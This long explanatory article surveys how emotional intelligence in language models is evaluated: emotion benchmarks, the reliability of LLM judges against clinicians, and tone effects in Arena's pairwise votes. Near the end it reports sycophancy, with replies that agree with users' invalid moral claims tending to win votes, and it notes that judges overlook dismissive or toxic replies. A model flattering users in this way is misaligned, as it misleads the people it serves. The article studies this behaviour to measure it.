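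Five of the 11 models had a negative tau. Gemini 3.1 Pro (−0.015) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−0.030) scored close to what random guessing would give. GPT-5.4, Qwen and Grok scored around −0.13, a weak negative correlation.

Models were also worse at tracking the moods of participants with a diagnosis. With partial credit, they averaged 0.202 for this group and 0.310 for the others, and all 11 models scored lower for the diagnosed group. Lubrano and colleagues suggest that the mood scale may suit these participants less well. But the group has only five people, and the published counts imply that one of them supplied 50 of its 93 conversations, so the gap may be due as much to how that person labels moods as to diagnosis.

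### Eleven people and their own replies

The whole benchmark has the same problem, because three participants supplied 128 of the 200 conversations and a model that happens to match their taste will do well. Lubrano and colleagues checked for this by ranking the models separately for each participant. One of the two Opus models came first at ranking replies for seven of the 11 participants, so the result doesn't depend on a single person, but the group is still very small and culturally narrow.

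The participant's own reply is a harder problem, because people will probably rank the reply they have just written to suit themselves first, the chatbot's second attempt, which used their stated preferences, next, and its first attempt last. A model could therefore score well by recognising which reply the person wrote, without understanding anything about that person. A model that favours polished machine prose would rank the person's reply last and get a negative tau.

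There is some evidence that recognising human writing helps models rank replies. Opus 4.6, the second-best model at ranking, was the only one that slightly favoured the participants' replies over its own drafts. But Opus 4.7 favoured its own drafts and still ranked replies best, so recognising human writing can't fully explain good ranking. Scoring only the choice between the two machine-written replies would be a good way to check how much it matters.

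The total score, and therefore the models' ranking, also depends on how much weight the researchers chose to give each skill. Mood labels count for 24%, predictions about the conversation as a whole for 27%, and the yes/no questions and reply comparisons together for 49%. Reply comparisons make up a third of that 49%, or about 16% of the total. Based on the published averages, if reply comparisons were dropped and the yes/no questions counted for the full 49%, Opus 4.6 would fall from first to about sixth. Qwen, the worst model at ranking replies, would rise from seventh to a near tie for first.

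It is also unclear what a good score would be. In a small pilot, three people did the same prediction task as the models on seven conversations. Their pairwise accuracy was 0.500, 0.631 and 0.722, so one did no better than guessing and one beat every model's overall average. They barely agreed on which reply the participant would prefer, with kappas from −0.02 to 0.23.

One of the three had been the participant in one of those conversations, and weeks later matched only 60% of their own earlier choices between replies. This is a single conversation, but it suggests that people's preferences are unstable and that 0.646 may be closer to the achievable maximum than it looks.

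### Naming a feeling and responding to it

Lv and colleagues' benchmark, FACET, compares models' knowledge of emotions with the quality of their replies. They tested nine models on its 480 items in English and Chinese. In items with an answer key, the model names an open or hidden emotion, predicts how someone will feel, picks a socially suitable response or judges how severe a crisis is. In the others, the model replies to someone describing a problem, and an LLM judge compares the replies in pairs. Lv and colleagues turn these comparisons into Elo ratings, which rise when a model wins and fall when it loses.

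GPT-5 ranked second of the nine models on the keyed items in both languages, but its replies ranked last in Chinese and eighth in English. Kimi-K2, an open Chinese model, scored lower on the keyed items, but its replies ranked second in Chinese and first in English.

One of the Chinese items shows the difference. A woman has prepared a candlelit anniversary dinner, but her husband comes home late without a gift, although he recently remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. Doubao, a model from ByteDance, pointed out that he could remember a colleague's occasion but not hers. GPT-5 briefly validated her feelings, then offered communication frameworks and a list of options.

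Lv and colleagues sort the models into three profiles by subtracting each model's standardised score on the keyed items from its standardised score for replies. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 scored higher on the keyed items, while Kimi-K2 and GLM-4.5 scored higher on replies. For Doubao, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, the difference varied with the language. Doubao's reply score was 1.90 above its keyed-item score in Chinese but 0.22 below it in English.

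Part of this split probably comes from the scoring. On the emotion-naming items, a model must match the expert's label exactly from a list of 62, which includes "annoyance", "irritability", "anger", "dissatisfaction" and "aversion". In one item, a junior employee responds coolly to vague criticism from a senior colleague. Most models called the feeling "grievance" and got no credit, because the expert's label was "aversion/dissatisfaction". AttuneBench's partial credit would score such an answer more fairly. No model got more than 38.33% of the hidden emotions right in English, and some of the errors may be due to vocabulary.

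Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the nine models tested, also rated the replies. Its ratings don't seem to have favoured its own replies much, since it came third in Chinese and seventh in English. The judging instructions matter more than any self-preference. Psychologists instructed the judge to mark down stock phrases, lists and long replies, so GPT-5's structured advice was bound to score badly. Professional judgment supports that standard, but no users confirmed it. The judge agreed moderately with three psychological experts on naturalness (a kappa of 0.57), although the other candidate judges did worse.

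In English, GPT-5's replies ranked last of the nine for matching the user's emotion and for sounding natural, but second for helping the user cope. Someone who wanted help with a decision might reasonably have preferred them.

### Mood over forty turns

FACET's replies are mostly single messages, and AttuneBench's longest conversation had 11 turns. *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories*, by Tan, Xiong and colleagues, presents ETrajEval, a framework that follows a user's mood for 40 turns. GPT-4o plays the user, starting from one of 118 distressing situations. The researchers also give some users bad news during the conversation. For example, a user who regrets past choices might be compared with more successful relatives at a family gathering. The model being tested doesn't see the news and has to infer from the user's messages that something has happened.

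A reward model scores the user's mood at each turn from negative to positive. Tan and colleagues first average these scores over the conversation. They then measure how well the model lifts low moods and prevents relapses:

ETV = Σ ω(eᵢ) · (eⱼ − eᵢ) · (mᵢⱼ − mⱼᵢ), summed over every pair of mood levels with eⱼ above eᵢ.

Here mᵢⱼ is the probability that a user at level *i* will be at level *j* after one more exchange. Suppose a user in a low mood has a 30% chance of moving to a neutral mood, and a user in a neutral mood has a 10% chance of returning to the low one. The net gain is 0.20. The formula multiplies this by the distance between the two moods and by a weight, ω, that is larger for lower starting moods. ETV stands for "emotional trajectory volatility", a confusing name because a higher score is better. A third measure compares the user's average mood before and after an exchange.

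Tan and colleagues tested 18 models. In English, users' average mood ranged from 33.9 out of 100 with a small Mistral model to 49.0 with Kimi-K2, which also had the highest ETV. DeepSeek-R1 came third for average mood in English but ninth for ETV, so its users' average mood was fairly good, but they didn't recover especially well from low points. A Doubao model built for playing characters did worse than the general-purpose Doubao on both measures.

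Following a conversation for this long could reveal a repetition of stock phrases that can't be seen in a single reply. But the formula assumes that the next mood depends only on the current one, which is doubtful when someone hears the same reassurance for the fifth time. Using GPT-4o to simulate the user is a bigger weakness. It may respond to comfort more readily than a distressed person would, and a closely related model, ChatGPT-4o-latest, came second in English on both measures.

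The mood scores are also less reliable in Chinese, where they matched human labels on about 75% of dialogues, compared with 90% in English. This makes the finding that models support people better in English uncertain. A better mood also isn't always a sign of better support. Distraction raised moods fastest, and flattery might raise them quickly too, but neither would necessarily help someone who has a decision to make.

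### One quantity or several

If emotional intelligence were one quantity, models that did well on one measure would tend to do well on the others. AttuneBench is the fairest test of this, because the same participants supplied every answer key. Across the 11 models' averages, the correlation between ranking replies and answering the yes/no questions is −0.36. This comparison is more direct than the −0.097 correlation, which pools 2,200 combinations of model and conversation and partly reflects which conversations were easy on which measure. With so few models, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.8 to +0.3, so a strong shared skill is unlikely but a weak one is possible.

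Mistral Large beat Opus 4.7 on the yes/no questions in every participant's conversations, but Opus 4.7 was far better at ranking replies overall. (Lubrano and colleagues write nine of 11 participants, but their per-person scores show all 11.) Noise can hide a skill that both tasks share, but it doesn't easily explain such a consistent reversal.

FACET supports the same conclusion but is weaker evidence, because the scoring changes along with the skill being tested. A model can correctly identify what someone feels and still reply badly, or it can reply well by a standard different from the judge's.

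Even in people, scores on different tests of emotional skill correlate only modestly. Schlegel and colleagues gave the same two tests of emotional understanding to two groups, and the correlation was 0.45 in one and 0.20 in the other. Some of the tests have low internal consistency, so the underlying abilities may be more closely related than these figures suggest.

For language models, "emotional intelligence" is better treated as a name for several measures than as a single score. One is knowledge of emotions, on which models do well. Another is predicting which reply a particular person will prefer, which is closer to user-preference fit. None of these benchmarks measures emotional resonance as the recipient judges it, because none has a real person in the conversation read the evaluated model's reply and report how it felt.

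## Language models as judges of empathy and tone

FACET and AttuneBench both used a language model to score the replies that other models wrote. Many evaluations of emotional tone now depend on such an LLM judge, mainly because human ratings are slow and expensive. For *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025), three experts with psychiatric training rated ten replies in each of 1,000 conversations, which took roughly 80 to 170 hours. By contrast, the usage fees for some 17,800 judged conversations in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) came to about $541.

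An evaluator sets up a judge by writing a prompt that contains a rubric, a scale, the conversation to be rated and usually a few scored examples. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar and colleagues told the model that it was an expert in empathic communication and showed it annotated exchanges. In one, a supporter urges someone too drained for yoga to push themselves, and the annotation explains why this sounds like not listening. They then gave the model three examples with expert scores, a conversation and a question, and asked for only a number. They set the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero so that repeated runs would give consistent scores.

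A judge can score consistently and still be inaccurate. Huang and colleagues found that scores varied about 15 times as much between different judges as between two runs of the same judge. Averaging repeated runs therefore does little to improve accuracy. Averaging scores from several models helps more, provided they don't all make the same mistakes.

The rubric also reflects a view of good support. Kumar and colleagues' prompt includes the instruction "Validate First, Solve Later", which is reasonable advice for a listener but wouldn't suit the nervous speaker who only wanted instructions. A judge with this prompt measures how well a reply follows one approach to listening, which isn't the same as how well it fits the user's preferences.

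### Experts, crowdworkers and models on the same conversations

Kumar and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, February 2026) compared ratings from communication scholars, language models and crowdworkers. They used 200 conversations, 50 from each of four datasets, in which a person responds to someone's problem. Each dataset has its own rating framework, and the four frameworks contain 21 items in total. Three scholars rated every item, giving 3,150 ratings. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave another 3,150, and crowdworkers gave 2,844.

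The median weighted kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between the experts and Gemini (the model used for the main analysis), and 0.33 between the experts and the crowd. The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowd, but the median of the item-by-item results is 0.33. Kappa varied widely between items.

| Item | Between experts | Experts and Gemini | Experts and crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
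| Practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Explorations (asks about the person's experiences and feelings) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Encouraging elaboration | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Understood (would make the person feel understood) | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Validating emotions | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Interpretations (communicates an understanding of the person) | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

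Experts agreed most on things they could point to in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice. They agreed less on whether a supporter had shown understanding, which takes more interpretation. Gemini mostly had trouble with the same items as the experts. Across the 21 items, the correlation between the first two columns is 0.67.

The comparison somewhat favors Gemini. Kumar and colleagues compared its ratings with the median of three experts' ratings, which is steadier than any single expert's, but they compared the experts with each other individually. Gemini also received a detailed framework and expert-scored examples from a team that included the three experts. The crowdworkers had little or no training, so their lower agreement may reflect worse instructions as well as worse judgment. Gemini did very well with the instructions it had, but calling it "as good as an expert" slightly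 overstates the result.

"Dismissing emotions" is the most worrying item, because a safety evaluator would particularly want to catch it. In one conversation the supporter says "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone has. One crowdworker agreed, but others labelled it as validation, encouragement to elaborate or a demonstration of understanding. Gemini's agreement with the experts on "Dismissing emotions" was only 0.17, and GPT-4o and Claude did no better.

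### Nine questions, nearly one answer

Many of the supposedly separate items turned out to measure nearly the same thing. Kumar and colleagues tested this with the variance inflation factor:

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²),

where R² is the share of the variation in one item that the other items can predict. If the others predict 90% of it, the VIF is 1 / 0.1 = 10, a common threshold for serious overlap. All three items in one framework exceeded 10, as did eight of the nine in another, which asks separately whether a reply would make someone feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen.

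A judge's agreement with experts on all nine of these therefore doesn't amount to nine separate confirmations, because the raters may have recorded one overall impression several times, as in *SENSE-7*. Practical advice and emotional support are easier to tell apart, so scoring them separately would be more informative than scoring "affirmed" and "accepted" separately.

### When the experts disagree

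Researchers usually validate a judge by comparing its scores with human labels, but this is only useful if people agree on the labels. On the "interpretations" item, two of the experts agreed fairly well with each other (0.62), while the third agreed much less with either of them (0.26 and 0.29). The median of three ratings tends to follow the two who agree, so Gemini's 0.59 may mostly reflect agreement with those two. Nothing in the data shows that the third expert was wrong.

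Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, found more severe disagreement. Three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies to invented mental health messages, after a 90-minute session to calibrate their use of the scales. For empathy, the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between replies, was 0.20. About four-fifths of the variation therefore came from the raters and other noise. Krippendorff's alpha was −0.02, about what chance would produce.

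Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists had different ideas of a good reply. The most lenient asked first whether the reply could hurt someone. Another worried that a cold or generic reply would make the person close the chat. The strictest wanted attention to cultural context and an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. On a scale for how clearly the reply explained the AI's limits, the lenient psychiatrist gave 170 replies a 4, and the strict one gave 163 of those a 2. Averaging the two scores gives a 3, so a judge model trained to predict the average could be very accurate without representing either psychiatrist's opinion.

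Jafari and colleagues conclude that adding experts won't resolve the disagreement. Stanford University's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing* (2026) reports that they later polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, and this group also split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness. Three raters are too few to show how common each view is, but enough to show that experienced clinicians can disagree for reasons that more training on the rubric wouldn't remove. An evaluator could build a separate judge for each view, as Jafari and colleagues recommend, or choose one standard and say so.

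Noisy human ratings also limit how well any judge can appear to do. If the ratings have reliability *r*, even a judge that measured the quality perfectly would be expected to correlate with them at only √*r*. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) includes data for checking this. People and a panel of three LLM judges rated 25 models on five traits, none of which was empathy. Across the models, human and judge ratings correlated at 0.63 for guardedness (caution and refusing ambiguous requests) but only 0.25 for deference (staying in scope and withholding judgment).

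The human ratings had a reliability of 0.62 for guardedness and 0.31 for deference, which limited the judges' correlation with them to about 0.79 and 0.56. The judges reached roughly 80% of the limit for guardedness and 45% for deference, so noise in the human ratings explains part of their poor result on deference but probably not all of it. With only 25 models, the deference estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.21 to 0.59.

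### Judges against clinicians who agreed

In *CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025), disagreement among the human raters can't explain the language model judges' errors. The researchers took 100 questions from a public counselling forum and collected four answers to each, one each from GPT-4, Llama 3.3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a therapist on the forum. One hundred mental health professionals rated the answers without knowing who had written them, with five raters per answer. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.83 for empathy and between 0.72 and 0.82 for the other rated scales.

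Surprisingly, these clinicians agreed well, while Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists did not. One likely reason is that each clinician saw four answers to the same question, and the answers differed a lot, with average empathy ranging from 2.72 out of 5 for the therapists to 4.22 for Llama. Reliability statistics rise when the rated items differ more, so high agreement here doesn't mean that clinicians would agree about two similar replies from good models.

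Li and colleagues gave nine LLM judges the same answers and criteria as the clinicians. Most judges scored the answers higher than the clinicians did. All nine judges gave every source the lowest possible toxicity score, including where clinicians had flagged something harmful or inappropriate. When asked to pick out problematic sentences, most judges found none of the toxic or factually wrong ones that at least two clinicians had marked.

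The evidence that judges *rank* models wrongly is weaker. Li and colleagues emphasise that every judge placed Gemini above GPT-4 for overall quality, whereas the clinicians placed it below, but the clinicians' averages were nearly tied at 3.26 and 3.28.

In a second test, ten clinicians wrote 120 questions designed to provoke specific failures, such as an apathetic tone or a judgmental one. Five others checked 1,080 replies from nine models for the intended failure, and eight LLM judges did the same. Li and colleagues report the results as F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged replies that really had the failure) and recall (the share of failures that the judge flagged):

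F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an F1 of only 0.50. The published failure rates imply that about 26% of replies had the intended failure, so a judge that flagged every reply would have an F1 of about 0.42. A judge that flagged nothing would be right 74% of the time, which equals the highest accuracy any of the eight judges achieved.

### Checking judges against other judges

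Huang and colleagues argue that people agree too little about emotional support for their ratings to serve as a standard, so researchers should test an evaluator in other ways. They check whether judges from different developers agree, whether findings hold with another judge, and whether the rubric ranks models in their known order of capability. Their five judges had correlations of 0.47 to 0.63 individually and about 0.84 as a panel. The correlation with human ratings of real support conversations was only about 0.40, and a measure that allows for tied ratings gave 0.15.

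Agreement between judges shows that a result doesn't depend on which model the evaluator chose. In *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), three judges from different companies ranked 20 models almost identically on mental health conversations, with a Kendall's tau of at least 0.92. But agreement can't reveal a mistake that all the judges share, and Kumar and colleagues' data seem to contain one. Their three models had an alpha of at least 0.51 with one another on every item, including "dismissing emotions", where all of them agreed poorly with the experts. That item would have passed a validation that used only models.

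Contreras found another kind of possible shared bias when he had the 25 models describe themselves in a questionnaire. On responsiveness, which covers adapting to and engaging with the user, their self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. The judges' ratings and the models' self-descriptions may reflect a similar standard for a helpful assistant, one that people don't fully share. The evidence is one uncorrected test (p = 0.04), and Contreras calls the result suggestive.

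Huang and colleagues have better evidence from testing the rubric on models built to behave in particular ways, where 13 of their 16 predictions about the scores came true. This shows that the judges can detect the intended behaviour, but not that people want it. The newest models scored lowest on "advice restraint", knowing when not to give advice. GPT-5 scored 2.44 points below GPT-4.1 on this 10-point scale, but users who want advice might prefer GPT-5's behaviour.

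### Family preference, length and warmth

A judge may favour replies from its own model family. To prevent this, Badawi and colleagues and Contreras did not let judges score their own family's replies. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested for this bias by having GPT-4o score five chatbots, including itself, in conversations with simulated users who became increasingly hostile or evasive. GPT-4o ranked itself first, but Gemini 2.5 also ranked GPT-4o first, and human ratings showed no unusual gap for GPT-4o. Strong self-preference is therefore unlikely in this case, although the other four chatbots were much smaller models and easy to beat.

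Changing the judge did affect a subtler finding about whether extra training on emotional support made Llama 3 more empathetic. GPT-4o gave the specially trained version's individual replies 6.81 out of 10 for empathy, compared with 6.47 for ordinary Llama 3, and Deng and colleagues treat this as a real improvement. Gemini scored the two versions almost equally, at 6.14 and 6.12, so judges that agree on which model is best overall can still disagree about whether a particular change worked.

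Length bias is well known, but these studies provide less evidence for it than their authors suggest. Deng and colleagues think long, repetitive replies inflated the scores for engagement. But the emotional-support version of Llama scored lower for engagement than ordinary Llama 3 despite writing longer replies (112 tokens, or word fragments, against 70), and GPT-4o scored highest with some of the shortest replies. In Contreras's study, the judges' ratings of verbosity had a correlation of 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. But the human ratings had a reliability of only 0.31, and a rough correction for this raises 0.44 to about 0.79, so noise could account for most of the apparent difference.

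It is harder to rule out that judges reward surface warmth, giving credit for sympathetic phrases whether or not they fit the person. All four judges in Badawi and colleagues' study scored empathy higher than the human experts did, by 0.58 to 0.82 points on a 5-point scale, but scored safety only 0.12 to 0.25 points higher. Rewarding surface warmth would also explain why judges miss dismissive remarks, which people often make in a friendly way. None of these studies tested this explanation directly, for example by adding stock sympathy to replies and checking whether the scores rose.

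### What a validation has to report

A sound validation first reports how well the human raters agreed, separately for each quality and in a form that readers can compare. Deng and colleagues reported agreement for each quality. Three trained annotators rated 70 of their conversations using the judge's rubric, with ICCs between 0.68 and 0.72. These ICCs measure the reliability of the three annotators' average, which is higher than that of one person's ratings. For empathy, 0.72 for the average corresponds to about 0.46 for one person. Jafari and colleagues' figure for empathy likewise rises from 0.20 for one rater to 0.44 for the average of three. In Deng and colleagues' study, the Spearman correlation between the judge and the annotators' average was 0.65 for empathy but 0.34 for ethical guidance, so the overall figure of 0.47 describes neither very well.

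The report should also separate ranking from scoring. Suppose experts rate three models 3, 3.5 and 4, and a judge rates them 4, 4.5 and 5. The judge gets the order and the gaps right but rates every model a point too high. An ICC for consistency excludes the extra point and equals 1, while an ICC for absolute agreement includes it and equals 0.33. Badawi and colleagues publish both. For empathy, their judges scored between 0.84 and 0.91 on consistency and between 0.29 and 0.50 on absolute agreement. Such a judge could help a developer choose between models, but the developer shouldn't publicize its average score for a model, because experts might give a different one.

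Even the good consistency figures are uncertain. Badawi and colleagues averaged each model's scores over 1,000 conversations before comparing them, which left nine averages per judge, one for each model. The 95% interval for Claude's consistency as a judge of empathy runs from 0.43 to 0.96. Consistent averages are also weak evidence that a judge can score a single reply correctly, which matters more if a developer uses the judge to train a model or to flag bad conversations.

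Evaluators who convert a scale into a yes-or-no label should also report the cut-off and the score that guessing would get. In one of Kumar and colleagues' comparisons, F1 ranged from 45% to 95% on the same ratings, depending only on where they divided the 7-point scale.

Finally, the evaluator must specify whose opinion the judge should predict. Kumar and colleagues' model agreed well with experts, but the experts agreed poorly with the people who received the replies. A developer who wants to know whether users felt understood would therefore need to compare the judge's assessments with the users' own.

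## Public votes between two replies, and how tone affects them

Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, collects users' own judgments on a far larger scale than any rater study. In June 2026 it reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. A visitor types a prompt and gets replies from two models, side by side. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor can keep chatting before voting for one of the replies, calling a tie or marking both as bad. The site picks the two models and reveals their names only after the vote. Visitors can also compare models they choose by name, but those votes don't count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

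Blind voting keeps a model's reputation out of the result. The voter also wrote the prompt, so the person judging the replies is the one who received them. The vote is quick and, unlike the thumbs-up button in a chatbot product, always compares two replies. It doesn't record how the person felt or whether either reply helped.

### From votes to scores

Models face different opponents, so a raw win rate would reward a model for meeting weak ones. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking competitors from paired comparisons. It gives each model *i* a score, βᵢ, and assumes that

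ln(p / (1 − p)) = βᵢ − βⱼ,

where p is the probability that model *i* beats model *j*. The left-hand side is the log-odds of a win. This is the reward model's formula in another form, except that here the score belongs to a model and not to a single reply. A logistic regression finds the scores that best fit all the votes.

Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of their battles. The log-odds of A winning are ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405. Leaderboards usually convert this to the Elo scale used in chess, where one unit of log-odds is about 174 points, so A leads B by about 70 points. If B leads a third model, C, by 70 points, the formula predicts that A will beat C 69% of the time, even if the two have never been compared. The formula uses only the gaps between scores, so a score of 1,500 has no meaning until the site fixes one model's score as a reference point.

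### Adding style to the regression

A model can earn its 70 points by being right more often or by writing replies that look better. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (2024), tried to separate the two by adding terms for style to the same regression:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = (βᵢ − βⱼ) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

Each z is a difference in style between the two replies, and each γ measures how strongly that difference is associated with winning. For length, z is based on the difference in tokens divided by the total, so a 20-token gap gives a ratio of 0.02 for replies of 500 and 520 tokens but 0.33 for replies of 20 and 40. This first version also included differences in the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Length mattered most by far. With style controlled, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet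 rose.

The regression can include emoji count and tone in the same way. Suppose A's replies are warmer than B's, and the tone terms account for 0.2 of A's lead of 0.405. The remaining 0.205 equals about 36 Elo points, and A's expected win rate against B at equal tone is 1 / (1 + e^−0.205), or about 55%.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) found similar effects of style in a different setting. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, interrupts people using its chat application and asks them to choose between two replies from unnamed models, one of which is the model they were talking to. A reply 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and a reply 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth.

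Users also tended to prefer replies that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people read the wait as a sign of deeper thinking, which would fit the earlier finding that perceived effort is associated with higher ratings of empathy. But slower models may also be better in ways the regression leaves out. Scale AI says tone can sway a vote, but it controls only for length, formatting and loading time.

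### The sentiment analysis of 2025

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), LMArena added tone to its regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash read each conversation and labelled the chatbot's tone as very positive, positive, neutral, negative or very negative. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic or cheerful, and "neutral" meant calm and factual. LMArena instructed Gemini to ignore the user's messages when labelling tone. LMArena ran the regression twice, the second time without length and formatting.

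| Term | Coefficient, all terms | Coefficient, emoji and tone only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 | not included |
| Headers | 0.029 | not included |
| Lists | 0.020 | not included |
| Bold text | 0.014 | not included |
| Emoji count | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 | −0.052 |
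| Very negative tone | −0.003 | 0.001 |

Controlling for style and tone together lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, and raised that of Claude 3.7. Tone seems to have mattered much less than length, and emoji hardly at all. The 0.2 in the worked example is therefore a high estimate of tone's effect. The coefficients for tone grew when LMArena did not control for length and formatting, which suggests that voters' apparent preference for cheerful replies is partly a preference for long, well-formatted ones.

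The raw differences look larger. Against neutral replies, very positive ones won 64% of the time, positive ones 59%, very negative ones 54% and negative ones only 36%. LMArena thinks very negative replies did surprisingly well because of prompts such as "Roast me", where people want the chatbot to be rude. That is plausible, but LMArena did not test it by separating out those prompts, and it gave no margin of error for the 54%. The win rates also don't account for which models wrote the cheerful replies. If stronger models are more cheerful, cheerful replies will win more often even if voters don't care about tone.

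The regression handles that problem by giving each model its own score, but it can't account for unmeasured differences between individual replies. LMArena's examples show how easily tone gets mixed up with quality. The reply it chose to illustrate a negative tone first tells the user that a word in their riddle was unnecessary, then wrongly concludes that Sally has seven sisters when she has one. A voter who rejected it may have been objecting to the wrong answer rather than the tone. The "very negative" example, by contrast, correctly tells a user that nobody ever moved Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge and calls the question nonsense.

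Refusals may cause a similar problem. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which measures the traits that human votes encourage, found that Arena voters tended to reject replies that refused to answer or had an avoidant tone. A classifier could easily label such replies as dismissive, and the regression would then count some of voters' dislike of refusals as dislike of negative tone.

LMArena acknowledges that the analysis is observational. A better test would be to rewrite one reply in several tones without changing the content, then randomly assign which version each voter sees. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang hoped to run randomised trials of this kind for length and formatting.

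### What Arena does about tone in 2026

LMArena said in April 2025 that it would soon add sentiment control to every category of the leaderboard, but it doesn't appear to have done so. The dataset of 140,000 conversations that it released that summer and described in *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* includes token and formatting counts for style control but no tone labels. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, which records method changes from July 2025, has no entry for sentiment control up to late October 2026.

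In May 2026, Arena added two more terms to the regression, one for a bias towards the reply on the left and one for the advantage a model gets when an earlier reply in the conversation came from the same developer. It also publishes its text leaderboard both with and without style control. Tone thus seems to count fully towards a model's score, except for the part that correlates with length and formatting.

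In July 2026 Arena wrote that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do." Its main worry is that a stylish reply can hide mistakes, so an automated system now extracts claims from the replies, checks them on the web, and awards the battle to the model whose claims are more likely to be true. Users can switch on a ranking that weights these results at 25% and human votes at 75%. Across models, human preference and factuality had only a weak positive correlation.

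### Should tone be removed?

If an evaluator wants to know which model is correct more often, tone is a confounder and controlling for it makes sense. Checking the facts directly is better still, since it doesn't depend on measuring tone well. But if the evaluator wants to know which model's replies suit people emotionally, tone is part of what they want to measure. If two models give the nervous speaker the same advice and one gives it more kindly, a ranking that controls for tone would place them equally and hide the difference the evaluator was looking for.

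Even with tone left in, an Arena score doesn't measure emotional resonance, because it combines accuracy, length, formatting, tone and everything else that affects a vote, and voters don't say which of these decided their vote. The tone coefficients don't measure resonance either, because the classifier was instructed to ignore what the user wrote. A cheerful reply to someone who has just won a promotion gets the same label as a cheerful reply to someone whose father has died, and the regression averages over both. Arena's explanation depends on what the user wanted in only one case, "Roast me". To study resonance, Arena would also have to label the user's situation and estimate each tone's effect separately for each kind of situation.

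Voters may reward flattery, which is a reason to be wary of leaving tone in. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an LLM judge to grade how far replies agreed with users in 12,759 Arena battles where the user had made a claim. The more agreeable reply won in 28.4% of battles and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 percentage points. In the remaining 51.8%, both replies were equally agreeable.

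The gap was 14.2 points on valid factual claims, where a preference for agreement is harmless, but 23.4 points on moral and interpersonal claims that the judge considered invalid, where a good reply would have disagreed. The 23.4-point estimate may be imprecise, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues reported on any category with more than 100 examples. It also doesn't describe people in general, since the gap on the same kind of claim was −2.3 points in a dataset from recruited annotators in five countries.

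Arena's fact-checking won't catch much flattery because it skips claims that nobody can verify on the web. Its examples include the opinion that a president is doing a good job. Telling someone that they were right to stop speaking to their sister would presumably go unchecked too. An evaluator therefore can't remove flattery by adding factuality to the votes, and removing positive tone would penalise appropriate kindness. It would be more useful to measure unjustified agreement separately and report it next to the ranking.

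### Who votes, and on what

Anyone can vote on Arena, but the people who do are not a random sample of chatbot users. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, describes them as a large community of model enthusiasts. Scale AI's own voters have a median age of 31, and 88.6% of them have been to college, so they are not typical either. Rankings split by voters' age or country can show differences in taste that an overall ranking hides.

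Votes about tone depend just as much on the prompts. In LMArena's 2025 data, 26% of prompts involved coding, 37% were hard prompts and 12% were creative writing, with some overlap. Slightly more than half were in English. None of the published categories covers emotional support. Arena also warns visitors not to include sensitive information, because it may share their conversations with developers and in public datasets. The warning is sensible, but it discourages the conversations in which tone matters most. Many votes about tone will come from people who asked for code or trivia and liked or disliked a cheerful reply.

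The share of such personal conversations has probably fallen further since May 2026, when Arena began counting votes from ordinary one-to-one chats that the site converts into battles. These chats contain more coding and longer, harder questions.

About 70% of the votes in the 2025 data were the first in their session, so most voters were reacting to an opening exchange. *Feedback Forensics* found that Arena votes slightly discourage replies that end with a follow-up question. Such a question may annoy somebody who wants a fact, but it may also give somebody who is upset a chance to say more. People can manipulate the votes, although Arena has filtered out users with statistically anomalous voting patterns since September 2025.

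### The dispute over private testing

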